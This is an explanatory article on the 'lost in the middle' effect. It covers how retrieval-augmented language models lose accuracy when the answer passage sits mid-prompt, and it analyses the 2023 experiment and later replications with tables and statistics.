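# Lost in the middle: how long or noisy retrieved context affects question answering by language models

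## How a language model answers from retrieved passages

"Lost in the middle" is the common name for a weakness of language models, which use information at the start and end of a long prompt better than information in between. The name comes from *Lost in the Middle*, in which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that a model's accuracy depended on the position of the passage containing the answer among the other passages in its prompt. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that adding one irrelevant sentence could make a model fail an arithmetic problem it otherwise solved.

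A long prompt can lead to a wrong answer in at least four ways. The evidence may be poorly positioned, a nearby passage may mislead the model, the length itself may reduce accuracy, or the evidence may be spread across several places. These causes are easy to confuse in experiments, because adding one passage lengthens the prompt, introduces text that could mislead the model, and shifts the other passages relative to the start and end of the prompt.

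### From a question to a prompt

Liu and colleagues use the example question "who got the first nobel prize in physics". A language model can try to answer it from its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Or a developer can connect the model to a search system so that it answers from passages the system fetches. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave this second approach its name, usually shortened to RAG. The search system is called the retriever, and the model that answers is called the reader.

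In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) built a retriever that ranks passages by comparing lists of numbers. They split the English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words and trained one neural network to turn a passage into a list of 768 numbers, and another to do the same for a question. The system scores a passage by multiplying its list and the question's list entry by entry and adding up the products. It computes the passage lists in advance, so for each new question it only has to compute one list and run a fast search for the highest scores. Older retrievers match keywords, which fails when the question and passage use different words. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* when the passage uses "villain".

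The k passages with the highest scores go into the prompt. In the Nobel example, the prompt begins with an instruction to answer "using only the provided search results (some of which might be irrelevant)". Five numbered passages follow, from articles on Asian Americans in science, the Nobel laureates in physics, scientists in general, Norwegian Americans and the physicist Maria Goeppert Mayer. The question comes last. The list of laureates contains the answer, Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. The prompt includes the other four passages because the retriever does not reliably rank the right one first.

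Recall measures that unreliability. It is the share of questions for which at least one of the top k passages contains the answer. On a standard set of Google queries, Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever reached 65.2% with five passages, 78.4% with 20 and 85.4% with 100. Going from 20 passages to 100 brings in the answer for seven more questions in every hundred. For the other 93, the 80 extra passages at best repeat an answer the reader already had. Whether a larger k helps depends on how well the reader handles the extra passages.

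If the reader could only copy words from the passages, its accuracy could not exceed recall. A reader that writes its own answer can do somewhat better. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Overall, it scored 44.5 on the same set of Google queries, while a model with 11 billion parameters and no passages scored 34.5. The system's reader had only 400 million parameters.

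In that first system, the reader took each passage separately, together with the question. The system then combined the resulting probabilities, giving more weight to passages that the retriever had scored highly. Liu and colleagues put all the passages into one prompt, one after another, which is now the usual practice. The order of the passages can affect the answer only when they share a prompt like this.

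### Inside the reader

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates an English token at about four characters, or three quarters of a word, and notes that the count varies by model. Liu and colleagues' prompts with 20 passages averaged 2,946 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of 2023, and 3,465 for the open model LongChat-13B.

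The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model accepts at once. The standard GPT-3.5-Turbo had a window of about 4,000 tokens, so 20 passages nearly filled it. Software developer Simon Willison noted in 2025 that both OpenAI and Google had models with windows of a million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists the same figure for a model released in September 2026, enough for about 6,800 passages of the size that Liu and colleagues used. The size of a window does not show how well the model uses the text in it.

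What the model does with those tokens depends on attention, the central operation of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced it. A Transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token and revises the lists layer by layer. Attention is the step in which one token's list takes in content from others. The model computes three shorter lists from each token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query with another token's key to get a score for how well the two match, turns the scores into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values:

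$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps long keys from producing huge scores, which would put nearly all the weight on a single token. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and add up to one.

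Suppose the text is "Röntgen excused himself", with one token per word, and the model is computing "himself". The scores are 2 for "Röntgen", 0 for "excused" and 1 for "himself". Raising $e$ to each score gives 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the values were the single numbers 10, 0 and 4, the result would be about 7.6, most of it from "Röntgen". Adding seven more tokens with a score of 0 lowers the weight on "Röntgen" from 0.67 to 0.41, although its score has not changed. A real model runs many such computations in parallel in every layer, and training can push the useful scores far above the rest, so the example illustrates how extra tokens can dilute attention but does not predict what a real model will do.

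In models that write text from left to right, a causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues implement the mask by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. The later word "himself" therefore has no influence when the model computes "excused". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the result as a table of weights with only zeros above the diagonal.

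In the Nobel prompt, the question comes after the passages, so the mask keeps it from influencing how the model processes them. The model can pick out the relevant information only while processing the question and writing the answer. The mask also lets every later token use information from the first token, while no other token in the prompt can use information from the last.

Apart from the mask, nothing in the attention formula depends on word order. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) shows that shuffling the input to unmasked attention only shuffles the outputs in the same way. Developers therefore add positional encoding, which gives the model information about each token's position. Rotary encoding, common in today's open models, groups the numbers in each query or key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair rotates by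 0.1 radians per token, its angles at tokens 10 and 12 differ by 0.2 radians, as do its angles at tokens 510 and 512. The score thus depends on the two tokens' content and the distance between them, with no separate term for where they are in the prompt.

Li points out that rotary encoding does not guarantee that the score falls steadily with distance. The pair in the example returns to its starting angle after about 63 tokens. Other pairs turn faster or slower, and the sum over all pairs may tend to decline with distance, but it doesn't have to for a particular query and key. Li also warns that a model can compute positions beyond the lengths used in training and still handle them badly.

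### Distractors, yardsticks and scores

A distractor is a passage or sentence in the prompt that does not help answer the question. A random distractor is unrelated to the question, as a passage about a river in Peru would be in the Nobel prompt. A hard distractor is on topic and looks as if it might contain the answer, like the passage on Goeppert Mayer, who won the physics prize decades after Röntgen. Retrievers return hard distractors because they choose passages that resemble the question. Liu and colleagues note that when the distractors are random, word overlap with the question is often enough to find the answer passage. A test with random distractors is therefore easier than the task a real RAG system faces.

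The literature compares a model's accuracy on retrieved passages with two baselines. Closed-book accuracy is measured with no passages, and oracle accuracy with only the passage that contains the answer. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, Liu and colleagues measured 56.1% closed-book and 88.3% oracle accuracy. A score near the oracle figure means that the other passages did little harm, while a score below the closed-book figure means that the model would have done better without the search. The closed-book comparison is slightly imperfect, because an instruction to use only the search results may stop a model from giving an answer that it would otherwise have produced from its parameters.

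Four question sets recur in the experiments:

- NaturalQuestions consists of real Google queries, with answers that annotators marked in Wikipedia articles. It is the set behind the recall figures above.
- TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, with their answers, collected from the web.
- PopQA asks about people, places and works that range from the famous to the obscure, so it includes many questions that a model cannot answer from its parameters.
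- HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles.

The scoring method can change results by several points. The strictest method, exact match, accepts a response only if it equals an entry on a list of accepted answers, ignoring minor differences such as articles and punctuation. Liu and colleagues use a looser string match that accepts any response containing a listed answer. If the list has only "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the reply "Wilhelm Röntgen" fails under both methods, while a reply that mentions the full name only to reject it passes under the looser one. The length of the list also matters. *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2020) reports 13.7 accepted answers per question in TriviaQA and 1.2 in NaturalQuestions. In many newer experiments, a second language model judges the response, given the question and the reference answer.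 It can accept a variant spelling but makes errors of its own.

If the reference answer is wrong, a correct answer can be marked wrong under any scoring method. For example, NaturalQuestions includes a question about which American football team Robert Griffin III plays for. The reference answer is "currently a free agent", but the copy of Wikipedia that researchers commonly search lists him with the Baltimore Ravens, so a model that answers from the passage is marked wrong. Liu and colleagues found similar results when they reran their test on only unambiguous questions, so such items do not explain the effect of position.

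### Work before 2023

Research on distracting text is older than RAG. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) took questions from SQuAD, each of which comes with one Wikipedia paragraph, and added a sentence to the end of the paragraph. A program wrote the sentence by changing key words in the question, inventing an answer of the right type and combining the two into a statement. For example, it turned the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" into a statement about an NBC division that handles foreign distribution. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer.

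Adding a distracting sentence to the passage lowered the average F1 score of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 measures the overlap in words between the given and the correct answer. The 36.4 is a worst case, because the procedure tried up to five sentences on each model and kept the most damaging. With one approved sentence chosen at random, the models still averaged only about 47, whereas people lost 3.4 points. Jia and Liang concluded that the models could not distinguish a sentence that answers a question from one that only shares words with it. However, these were small models trained for this one task, and the sentences were designed to fool them.

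*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) is the early reference point for how language models use distant text. It studied LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads tokens in order and carries forward a running summary, by altering the preceding text in controlled ways to see when next-word prediction got worse. The models used about 200 tokens on average. Beyond the most recent 50, shuffling the words made almost no difference but replacing them did, so the models retained roughly the topic of the distant text. They showed an advantage for recent text (recency) but not for the earliest text (primacy). The LSTM design partly explains this, because old information has to survive every later update of the summary. In a Transformer, attention connects any token to any earlier one in a single step.

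The U-shaped curve that Liu and colleagues found in language models resembles the serial-position effect, long known to psychologists, in which people who recall a list in any order remember the first and last items best. Liu and colleagues trace the effect to Hermann Ebbinghaus and to a 1962 study by Bennet Murdock. They call the resemblance perhaps surprising, since attention is technically as able to retrieve a token from the middle of the prompt as from anywhere else. People in such experiments also have to recall the list from memory, while a Transformer has the whole prompt available as it writes.

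## Moving the answer passage: the experiment of Liu et al.

Liu and colleagues obtained their U-shaped curve by moving only the answer passage within a prompt and leaving everything else the same. They posted the study in July 2023, and the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* published it in February 2024. The scores are for models of that time, but later researchers have reused the layout and sometimes the original data.

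### Twenty passages, five positions

Liu and colleagues used 2,655 queries from NaturalQuestions, keeping only those whose answer the annotators had found in a paragraph rather than in a table or list. The answer passage is a piece of about 100 words from that paragraph. The distractors are all hard ones. They are the Wikipedia passages that a retriever called Contriever ranked highest for each query, excluding any that contained one of the listed answers.

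In a prompt of 20 passages, the 19 distractors are ordered by decreasing relevance, and the answer passage comes 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. For the Nobel question, this gives five prompts that all end with the question and differ only in the position of the list of laureates. A model that used every part of its prompt equally well would do equally well on all five. Liu and colleagues also tested three positions with ten passages and seven positions with 30.

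They tested six models, which come from four families:

- OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, in a standard version with a window of about 4,000 tokens and an extended one with 16,000
- Anthropic's Claude-1.3, with windows of 8,000 and 100,000 tokens
- MPT-30B-Instruct, an open model with a window of 8,000 tokens
- LongChat-13B, an open model with a window of 16,000 tokens

Every model always generated the most probable next token, so sampling added no randomness. With 2,655 questions, an accuracy near 55% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a one-point difference between two positions is little evidence that position matters.

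The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly with 20 passages. The outer columns show the two baselines, closed-book and oracle accuracy.

| Model | No passages | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Answer passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) | 56.0 | 75.7 | 57.3 | 54.1 | 55.4 | 63.1 | 88.6 |
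| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| Claude-1.3 (100K) | 48.2 | 59.8 | 55.9 | 57.0 | 57.4 | 60.0 | 76.4 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo shows the effect most clearly. On its own, the answer passage raises the model's accuracy from 56.1% to 88.3%, a gain of 32.2 points. If the model scores $a$ percent with the passage at some position among the 20, the share of the gain that it keeps is

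$$\frac{a - 56.1}{88.3 - 56.1}$$

With the answer passage first, the model keeps 61% of the gain from a perfect search result (19.7 divided by 32.2). Moving the passage to fifth place, a shift of perhaps 600 tokens, reduces this share to 3%. The share is −7% in tenth place and −2% in 15th, because accuracy there is lower than with no passages at all. In last place it recovers to 22%.

The negative figures also imply that the prompt led the model to get some questions wrong that it could answer without it. With the answer passage in tenth place, accuracy is 2.3 points below closed-book accuracy, so the model answered at least 2.3% of the questions correctly from its parameters but wrongly when the prompt contained the answer. The true share is probably higher, since the passage must have helped with some other questions. Part of the loss may come from the instruction to use only the search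 results.

### How far the models differed

In the 20-passage test, only the two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo showed the drop of more than 20 points that people often cite from this experiment. Their accuracy differed by 22.0 and 21.6 points between the best and worst positions. The difference was 16.1 points for LongChat-13B, 4.5 for MPT-30B-Instruct and about 4 for both versions of Claude-1.3. GPT-3.5-Turbo was also the only family to fall below its closed-book accuracy. Even in its worst position, Claude-1.3 stayed 7.6 points above its closed-book accuracy, LongChat 17.5 and MPT 20.3.

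The curves also differ in shape. GPT-3.5-Turbo did far better with the answer passage at the start than at the end. Claude-1.3 did equally well at both ends, with a shallow dip between them, and MPT did best with the passage at the end. LongChat fell from 68.6% with the passage first to 52.5% with it 15th and regained only 2.5 points with it last, so its curve is mostly a decline rather than a U.

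Some later accounts overlook these differences. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) says that the loss in the middle is more than 30% and has been replicated across six model families, one of which, Cohere's Command, is not in the tables. The tables do contain one loss above 30%, if it is measured relative to the best score. With 30 passages, the extended GPT-3.5-Turbo dropped from 73.4% to 50.5%, a relative loss of 31%. For Claude-1.3 with 20 passages, the same calculation gives 7%. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the 20-point drop specifically to GPT-3.5, which matches the tables.

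The models differ so much that the position of the answer passage can change which one looks better. GPT-3.5-Turbo beat Claude-1.3 by 15.9 points when the answer passage came first, but trailed it by 3.0 points when the passage came tenth. A developer who tested only prompts with the answer passage first would have chosen GPT-3.5-Turbo, which might have been the worse choice if the retriever often put that passage further down.

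Position was also not the only source of loss, and for some models it was the smaller one. Claude-1.3 scored 76.1% with the answer passage alone and 60.1% with the same passage in its best position among 20. The other 19 passages therefore cost it 16.0 points even in the most favorable arrangement, and the worst arrangement cost it 4.2 more. The same subtraction for each family gives:

| Model | Points lost with the answer passage in its best position | Further points lost in its worst position |
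|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 12.5 | 22.0 |
| LongChat-13B | 14.8 | 16.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Claude-1.3 | 16.0 | 4.2 |

For MPT and Claude, simply including the other passages in the prompt caused most of the drop in accuracy. The experiment cannot show whether those passages misled the models or only made the prompt longer.

### The position gap as a criterion

Liu and colleagues propose a condition for anyone who wants to claim that a model uses long prompts robustly: its accuracy in the best and in the worst position should hardly differ. If $a_i$ is the accuracy with the answer passage at position $i$, the position gap is

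$$\Delta = \max_i a_i - \min_i a_i$$

Liu et al. present a small gap as necessary, but it is not sufficient, because a model that ignored its passages altogether would have a gap of zero. In the 20-passage test, MPT-30B-Instruct has one of the smallest gaps and also the lowest average accuracy, about 53%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo has the largest gap and the highest average, about 61%. The gap is therefore informative only alongside the accuracy and the two baselines.

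The difference between the highest and lowest of several scores also tends to come out too large, because chance alone will push it above zero even if position has no effect on the model's scores. This matters little for a gap of 22 points on 2,655 questions, but more for a gap of two or three points on a few hundred.

### Ten passages, thirty passages and larger windows

For GPT-3.5-Turbo, ten passages came to about 1,500 tokens, 20 to about 2,900 and 30 to about 4,400. The longest prompts did not fit the standard version, but the extended version could read all three. Its results show where the extra passages did harm:

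| Passages in the prompt | Answer passage first | Answer passage fifth | Answer passage last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.9 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| 20 | 75.7 | 57.3 | 63.1 |
| 30 | 73.4 | 55.1 | 63.7 |

Tripling the number of passages from 10 to 30 did not lower the model's score when the answer passage came last, but lowered it by 3.5 points when the passage came first and by 5.9 points when it came fifth. The lowest score in the 30-passage test was 50.5%, when the answer passage was tenth. The position gap grew from 15.9 to 21.6 and then to 22.9 points as the number of passages increased.

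This pattern did not hold for every model family. Claude-1.3's gap stayed between 4 and 5 points at all three lengths. MPT-30B-Instruct's gap barely changed because its accuracy fell wherever the answer passage stood, a loss that cannot be seen from position gaps alone. Between 10 and 30 passages, its accuracy fell from 60.2% to 51.6% with the answer passage first and from 59.7% to 54.1% with it last.

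On the same 20-passage prompts, the versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo with standard and extended context windows never differed by more than 0.3 points, and the two versions of Claude-1.3 never differed by more than 0.2. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model with a larger window is not necessarily better at using what is in it. The scores support this, but they are so close that each pair may be nearly the same model with a different input limit. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023), in *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models*, note that OpenAI had published no details of how it extended the window. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether training on longer texts would have helped.

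### Looking up random strings

To answer a question from passages, a model has to interpret the question, identify the passage that answers it, pick out the right words and avoid answering from the distractors. Liu and colleagues built a second test, with no natural language in the data, to isolate the ability to find something in a prompt.

The prompt lists pairs of keys and values, all randomly generated 36-character identifiers. It then gives one of the keys, and the model has to return its value. Liu and colleagues used lists of 75, 140 and 300 pairs, with 500 examples of each length, and again moved the relevant pair to different places in the list. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the prompts averaged about 3,800, 7,000 and 14,900 tokens, or about 50 tokens per pair. Even the 75-pair prompts were longer than those with 20 passages.

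A model cannot have learned the value beforehand and cannot guess it, so closed-book accuracy is zero. No pair is ambiguous or a more plausible answer than the others. The model only has to match a string exactly and copy the one beside it.

Both versions of Claude-1.3 retrieved the value almost perfectly at every length. The other models struggled, mostly with 140 or 300 pairs, and MPT-30B-Instruct and both versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo did worst when the relevant pair was in the middle. With 300 pairs, the extended GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% in its worst position, but giving the key before the list as well as after it removed the problem. With 140 pairs, when the relevant pair was at the start of the list, LongChat tended to write a program for looking up the key instead of giving the value. This counted as a wrong answer, so its low score there reflects a misunderstanding of the task more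 than a failure to find the value.

GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT perform worse when the relevant information is in the middle of the context, even when the task is to copy a string, so this weakness does not depend on language, background knowledge or distractors that look like answers.

Claude could retrieve an exact string from about 15,000 tokens, but it lost between 16 and 20 points when it had to find an answer among 20 passages, in a prompt a fifth as long. The model probably had trouble telling which passage answered the question, since an inability to reach text in the middle cannot explain that loss. This is also a reason for caution about lookup tests in general, because a nearly perfect score on one did not predict good use of passages.

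### Checks on the result

Several features of the main experiment could have produced the curve even if the models had no real weakness, so Liu and colleagues reran the test, changing one feature at a time.

*Ambiguous questions.* A distractor can contain an acceptable answer that is not on the list, and a model that gives this answer is marked wrong. The curves were similar on the unambiguous questions alone, which also rules out these unlisted answers as the cause.

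The original prompts listed the distractors from most to least relevant. Search engines also list the best result first, so a model may have learned from its training text to give the first result more weight, which would favor an answer passage in first place. Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors and added a sentence to the instruction stating that the order was random. The accuracy curve kept its U shape. Accuracy fell slightly when the answer passage came first and rose slightly when it was in the middle or at the end, so this learned habit may account for a small part of the first position's advantage. Shuffling also keeps the answer passage's neighbors from changing systematically with its position. When the distractors are sorted, an answer passage in first place is followed by the most tempting distractor, while one in last place comes after the least tempting.

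Liu and colleagues tested whether position mattered only because the models could not tell the answer passage from distractors that resembled it. When the distractors were random Wikipedia passages instead, all the models scored higher, but their accuracy still depended on the position of the answer passage. Liu and colleagues conclude that failure to identify the relevant passage does not fully explain the effect of position.

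Later evidence on this last point is mixed. In a closely related test, *Lost but Not Only in the Middle* (Hutter, Rau and colleagues, 2025) placed the answer passage at every possible position in prompts of five or ten passages. Position had a significant effect on the three larger models (Llama-2 7B, Solar and Mixtral) with hard distractors, but not with random ones. For Llama-2 with five passages, moving the answer passage from first to last lowered the score by about 12% among hard distractors and about 1% among random ones. The models were different from those in the 2023 experiment and most of the prompts there were longer, so the two results do not contradict each other outright. Together they suggest that position matters most when the right passage is hard to recognize, and that a test with random distractors will underestimate the effect of position in a real search system. The 2026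 study by Li and colleagues calls for the same caution because it also used random distractors. It tested newer models with the 20-passage layout and found gaps of only 2.1 to 6.8 points in English.

GPT-4 was the most capable model available to Liu and colleagues, but running all their experiments on it would have cost more than $6,000, so they tested it on 500 randomly chosen questions with 20 passages each. It scored higher than every other model but still did best when the answer passage was at the start or the end. The problem was therefore not limited to the weaker models of 2023. With 500 questions, the standard error of each score is about two points, so the results show that GPT-4's accuracy dropped when the answer passage was in the middle, but give only a rough estimate of how much.

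### What the design leaves open

The questions come from Wikipedia, and the models' training data included a great deal of Wikipedia. GPT-3.5-Turbo could answer more than half of the questions with no passages at all, so its scores reflect both what it learned in training and how well it uses the passages. To remove the effect of training, Peysakhovich and Lerer had a language model write short biographies of invented people and asked 990 questions about them, such as the birthplace of an Argentine economist named Amalia Varela. Biographies of other invented people served as distractors and filled the prompt to 1,000, 16,000 or 30,000 tokens. Accuracy again dipped when the answer was in the middle, so the dip does not depend on facts learned in training. Placing the answer near the end helped across models and prompt lengths, but the benefit of placing it near the start was less general and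 shrank as the prompts grew. GPT-3.5-Turbo's large advantage when the answer is in the first passage may therefore be less typical than the U shape suggests.

Hutter and colleagues also found curves that were not U-shaped. Among hard distractors, Llama-2 and Solar did worse with the answer passage at the end, while Mixtral did worse with it at the beginning. On five-passage prompts made from HotpotQA questions, Llama-2 did better with the answer passage in the middle than at either end, the reverse of the 2023 curve. A small replication posted on the forum LessWrong, *Lost in the Middle Replicates*, used the original ten-passage data and a compressed version of Llama-2 7B. Performance again dipped in the middle, but the replication's author compared the curve to a Nike swoosh, with one side higher than the other. The dip in the middle seems to be a more reliable finding than any particular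 curve shape, though the HotpotQA result is an exception.

The 2023 experiment also held the size of the answer passage constant. Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) varied it in *Lost in the Haystack*. For NaturalQuestions, they used the sentence with the answer, the paragraph around it, or that paragraph plus the four before and four after. Without distractors, the shortest version was about as useful as the longest. Llama-3.1 405B scored 81% with the sentence and 80% with the long text. Among some 20,000 tokens of distractors, the seven models they tested did worse with the shorter versions and depended more on position, with accuracy falling as the answer came later in the prompt. The 100-word passages in the 2023 experiment are somewhere in the middle of this range. The position gap could therefore be larger than in the 2023 tables for a system that gives its model single sentences,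 and smaller for one that gives it whole pages.

Every prompt in the main experiment contained exactly one answer passage, whereas a real retriever often returns several or none. When Liu and colleagues tried an ordinary retriever, using more than 20 passages improved accuracy by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude-1.3. In that test, however, they did not control the position of the evidence or the number of passages containing it.

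## Repeating the position test on models of 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, Li and colleagues repeated the 20-passage test on eight newer models. The models ranged in size from Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, to models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The researchers put the answer passage in the same five positions as in 2023. They used 500 questions each in English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish from MLQA, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages in several languages.

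The table shows the position gap in percentage points for models that answered without first writing out a long chain of reasoning.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
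| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

In English, only the smallest model has a gap above 3.5 points. All the gaps are far smaller than GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22 points in 2023, but Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct already had gaps of only 4 to 5 points that year.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models depend less on position. Their results from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters support this in all four languages, but the evidence above 8 billion is mixed. The Spanish gap of the Qwen3 models keeps shrinking, to 1.2 points at 235 billion parameters, but their Arabic gap grows from 2.3 to 5.5 points over the same range. The two DeepSeek models, which are larger still, have Arabic gaps of just over 6 points. Averaged over the four languages, DeepSeek-V4 has the same gap as Qwen3-8B, 4.1 points.

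### How large a gap chance alone produces

Many of these gaps are so small that they may be due to chance. Chance usually produces a gap above zero even when position has no effect, and the size of that gap depends on how many answers change when the passage moves. Li and colleagues used the same 500 questions at every position, so a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to the gap.

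Suppose that between any two positions a share $d$ of the questions changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and that both directions are equally likely. With $n$ questions, the difference between the scores at two positions then has a variance of $d/n$. Each position contributes half of this, so the noise in a single score is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

For five such scores, the highest and lowest differ by $2.33s$ on average, and by more than $3.86s$ one time in 20. With 500 questions, this gives:

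| Share of questions that change between two positions | Average gap from chance alone | Gap that chance exceeds one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 3.3 | 5.5 |

If one answer in ten changes, a model with no position effect would have an average gap of 2.3 points by chance. Six of the eight models have English gaps close to that, between 2.1 and 2.8 points, and Qwen3-8B's gap of 3.5 points would not be unusual either. Reusing the same questions at each position greatly reduces the gap expected by chance. With 500 different questions at each position, a model that was 70% accurate everywhere would have an average gap of 4.8 points.

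Chance is a less likely explanation for the larger gaps. It would produce Qwen3-1.7B's 6.8-point gap at least one time in 20 only if 31% of the model's answers changed between positions. For DeepSeek-V4's 6.2-point gap in Arabic, the figure is 26%. But the table contains 32 gaps, so one or two of them should pass the one-in-20 limit by chance.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, test for a position effect without guessing $d$. They shuffle each question's five results among the five positions, which removes any real effect of position, and then measure how much the scores still vary. In one test, a retrained version of the open model Vicuna-7B scored between 63.7% and 67.7% on 452 questions, depending on position. Shuffling produced at least as much variation 7% of the time, so even this 4.0-point gap could be due to chance.

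The shape of the curves is some evidence of a real effect. Most of the models that Li and colleagues tested did better with the answer passage at the start or end than in the middle. If the differences were due to chance, the lowest score could fall at any of the five positions. But the models all answered the same questions, so chance features of those questions could have affected several models in the same way.

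### The same layout with hard distractors

Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random from the other passages in MLQA, which made their test easier than the one in 2023. Ma and colleagues reused the 2023 data, which has hard distractors. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model slightly smaller than Qwen3-8B, on 452 questions and had another model judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by the answer passage's position in the list.

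| Passages in the prompt | First | About a quarter in | About halfway | About three quarters in | Last | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67.9 | 63.5 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 67.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 58.8 | 62.4 | 8.2 |
| 30 | 67.3 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 56.4 | 63.1 | 13.5 |

Tripling the number of passages lowered the score by less than one point when the answer passage came first, and by 8.6 points when it was halfway through. The gap with 20 passages is more than twice Qwen3-8B's English gap. The two experiments also used different questions, scoring methods and generations of model, so the distractors may not explain the whole difference.

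Larger models did better here too, but position still affected their accuracy. With 30 passages, accuracy was 13.6 points higher at the two ends of the list than in the middle for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 9.0 points higher for Qwen2.5-14B. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) also shows a U-shaped curve for three sizes of Qwen3, the model family that makes up most of Li and colleagues' table.

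Hard distractors do not always produce a large gap. Ma and colleagues tested five models with up to 32 billion parameters on TriviaQA questions, using 19 distractors from a keyword search. The models scored only 2.6 to 6.3 points higher when the answer was at the ends of the context than when it was in the middle.

### Thinking before answering

A thinking model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 with thinking on and off, and found that accuracy varied less with position when it was on. They call thinking models nearly immune to position, but for the 20-passage test they plot the results with thinking on and don't give the size of the gaps. Without thinking, the English gaps were 2.1 and 2.7 points, about what chance would produce, so there was little to reduce. The Arabic gaps were about 6 points, which left more room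 for improvement.

To find out why thinking helps, they compared the two modes of DeepSeek-V3.2. For each question, the model got one point for every position at which it answered correctly, so scores could range from 0 to 5. They then examined 65 questions on which the thinking mode scored higher. In 38% of them, the model without thinking failed to compare or reconcile conflicting passages. In 28%, it missed the most relevant passage, although it often cited others in support. They found no clear explanation for the remaining 34%.

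The number of conflicts is surprisingly high for randomly drawn distractors. Crowdworkers wrote each MLQA question while looking at a particular passage, so some questions may be too vague to identify that passage among 20.

The analysis is better at explaining why thinking raises accuracy than why it flattens the curve. If the thinking mode gets a question right at all five positions and the other mode gets it wrong at all five, the question counts as a large advantage for thinking but adds nothing to either mode's position gap.

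Li and colleagues do give figures for a related test on multiple-choice questions, in which they moved the correct option between A and D. The test used about 14,000 questions, so chance affects the results much less. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap between positions from 15.3 to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B, from 12.1 to 2.7 for Qwen3-235B and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points with or without reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 1.6 to 3.4. Reasoning therefore usually reduces the gap, at least when the model chooses among four short options next to the question.

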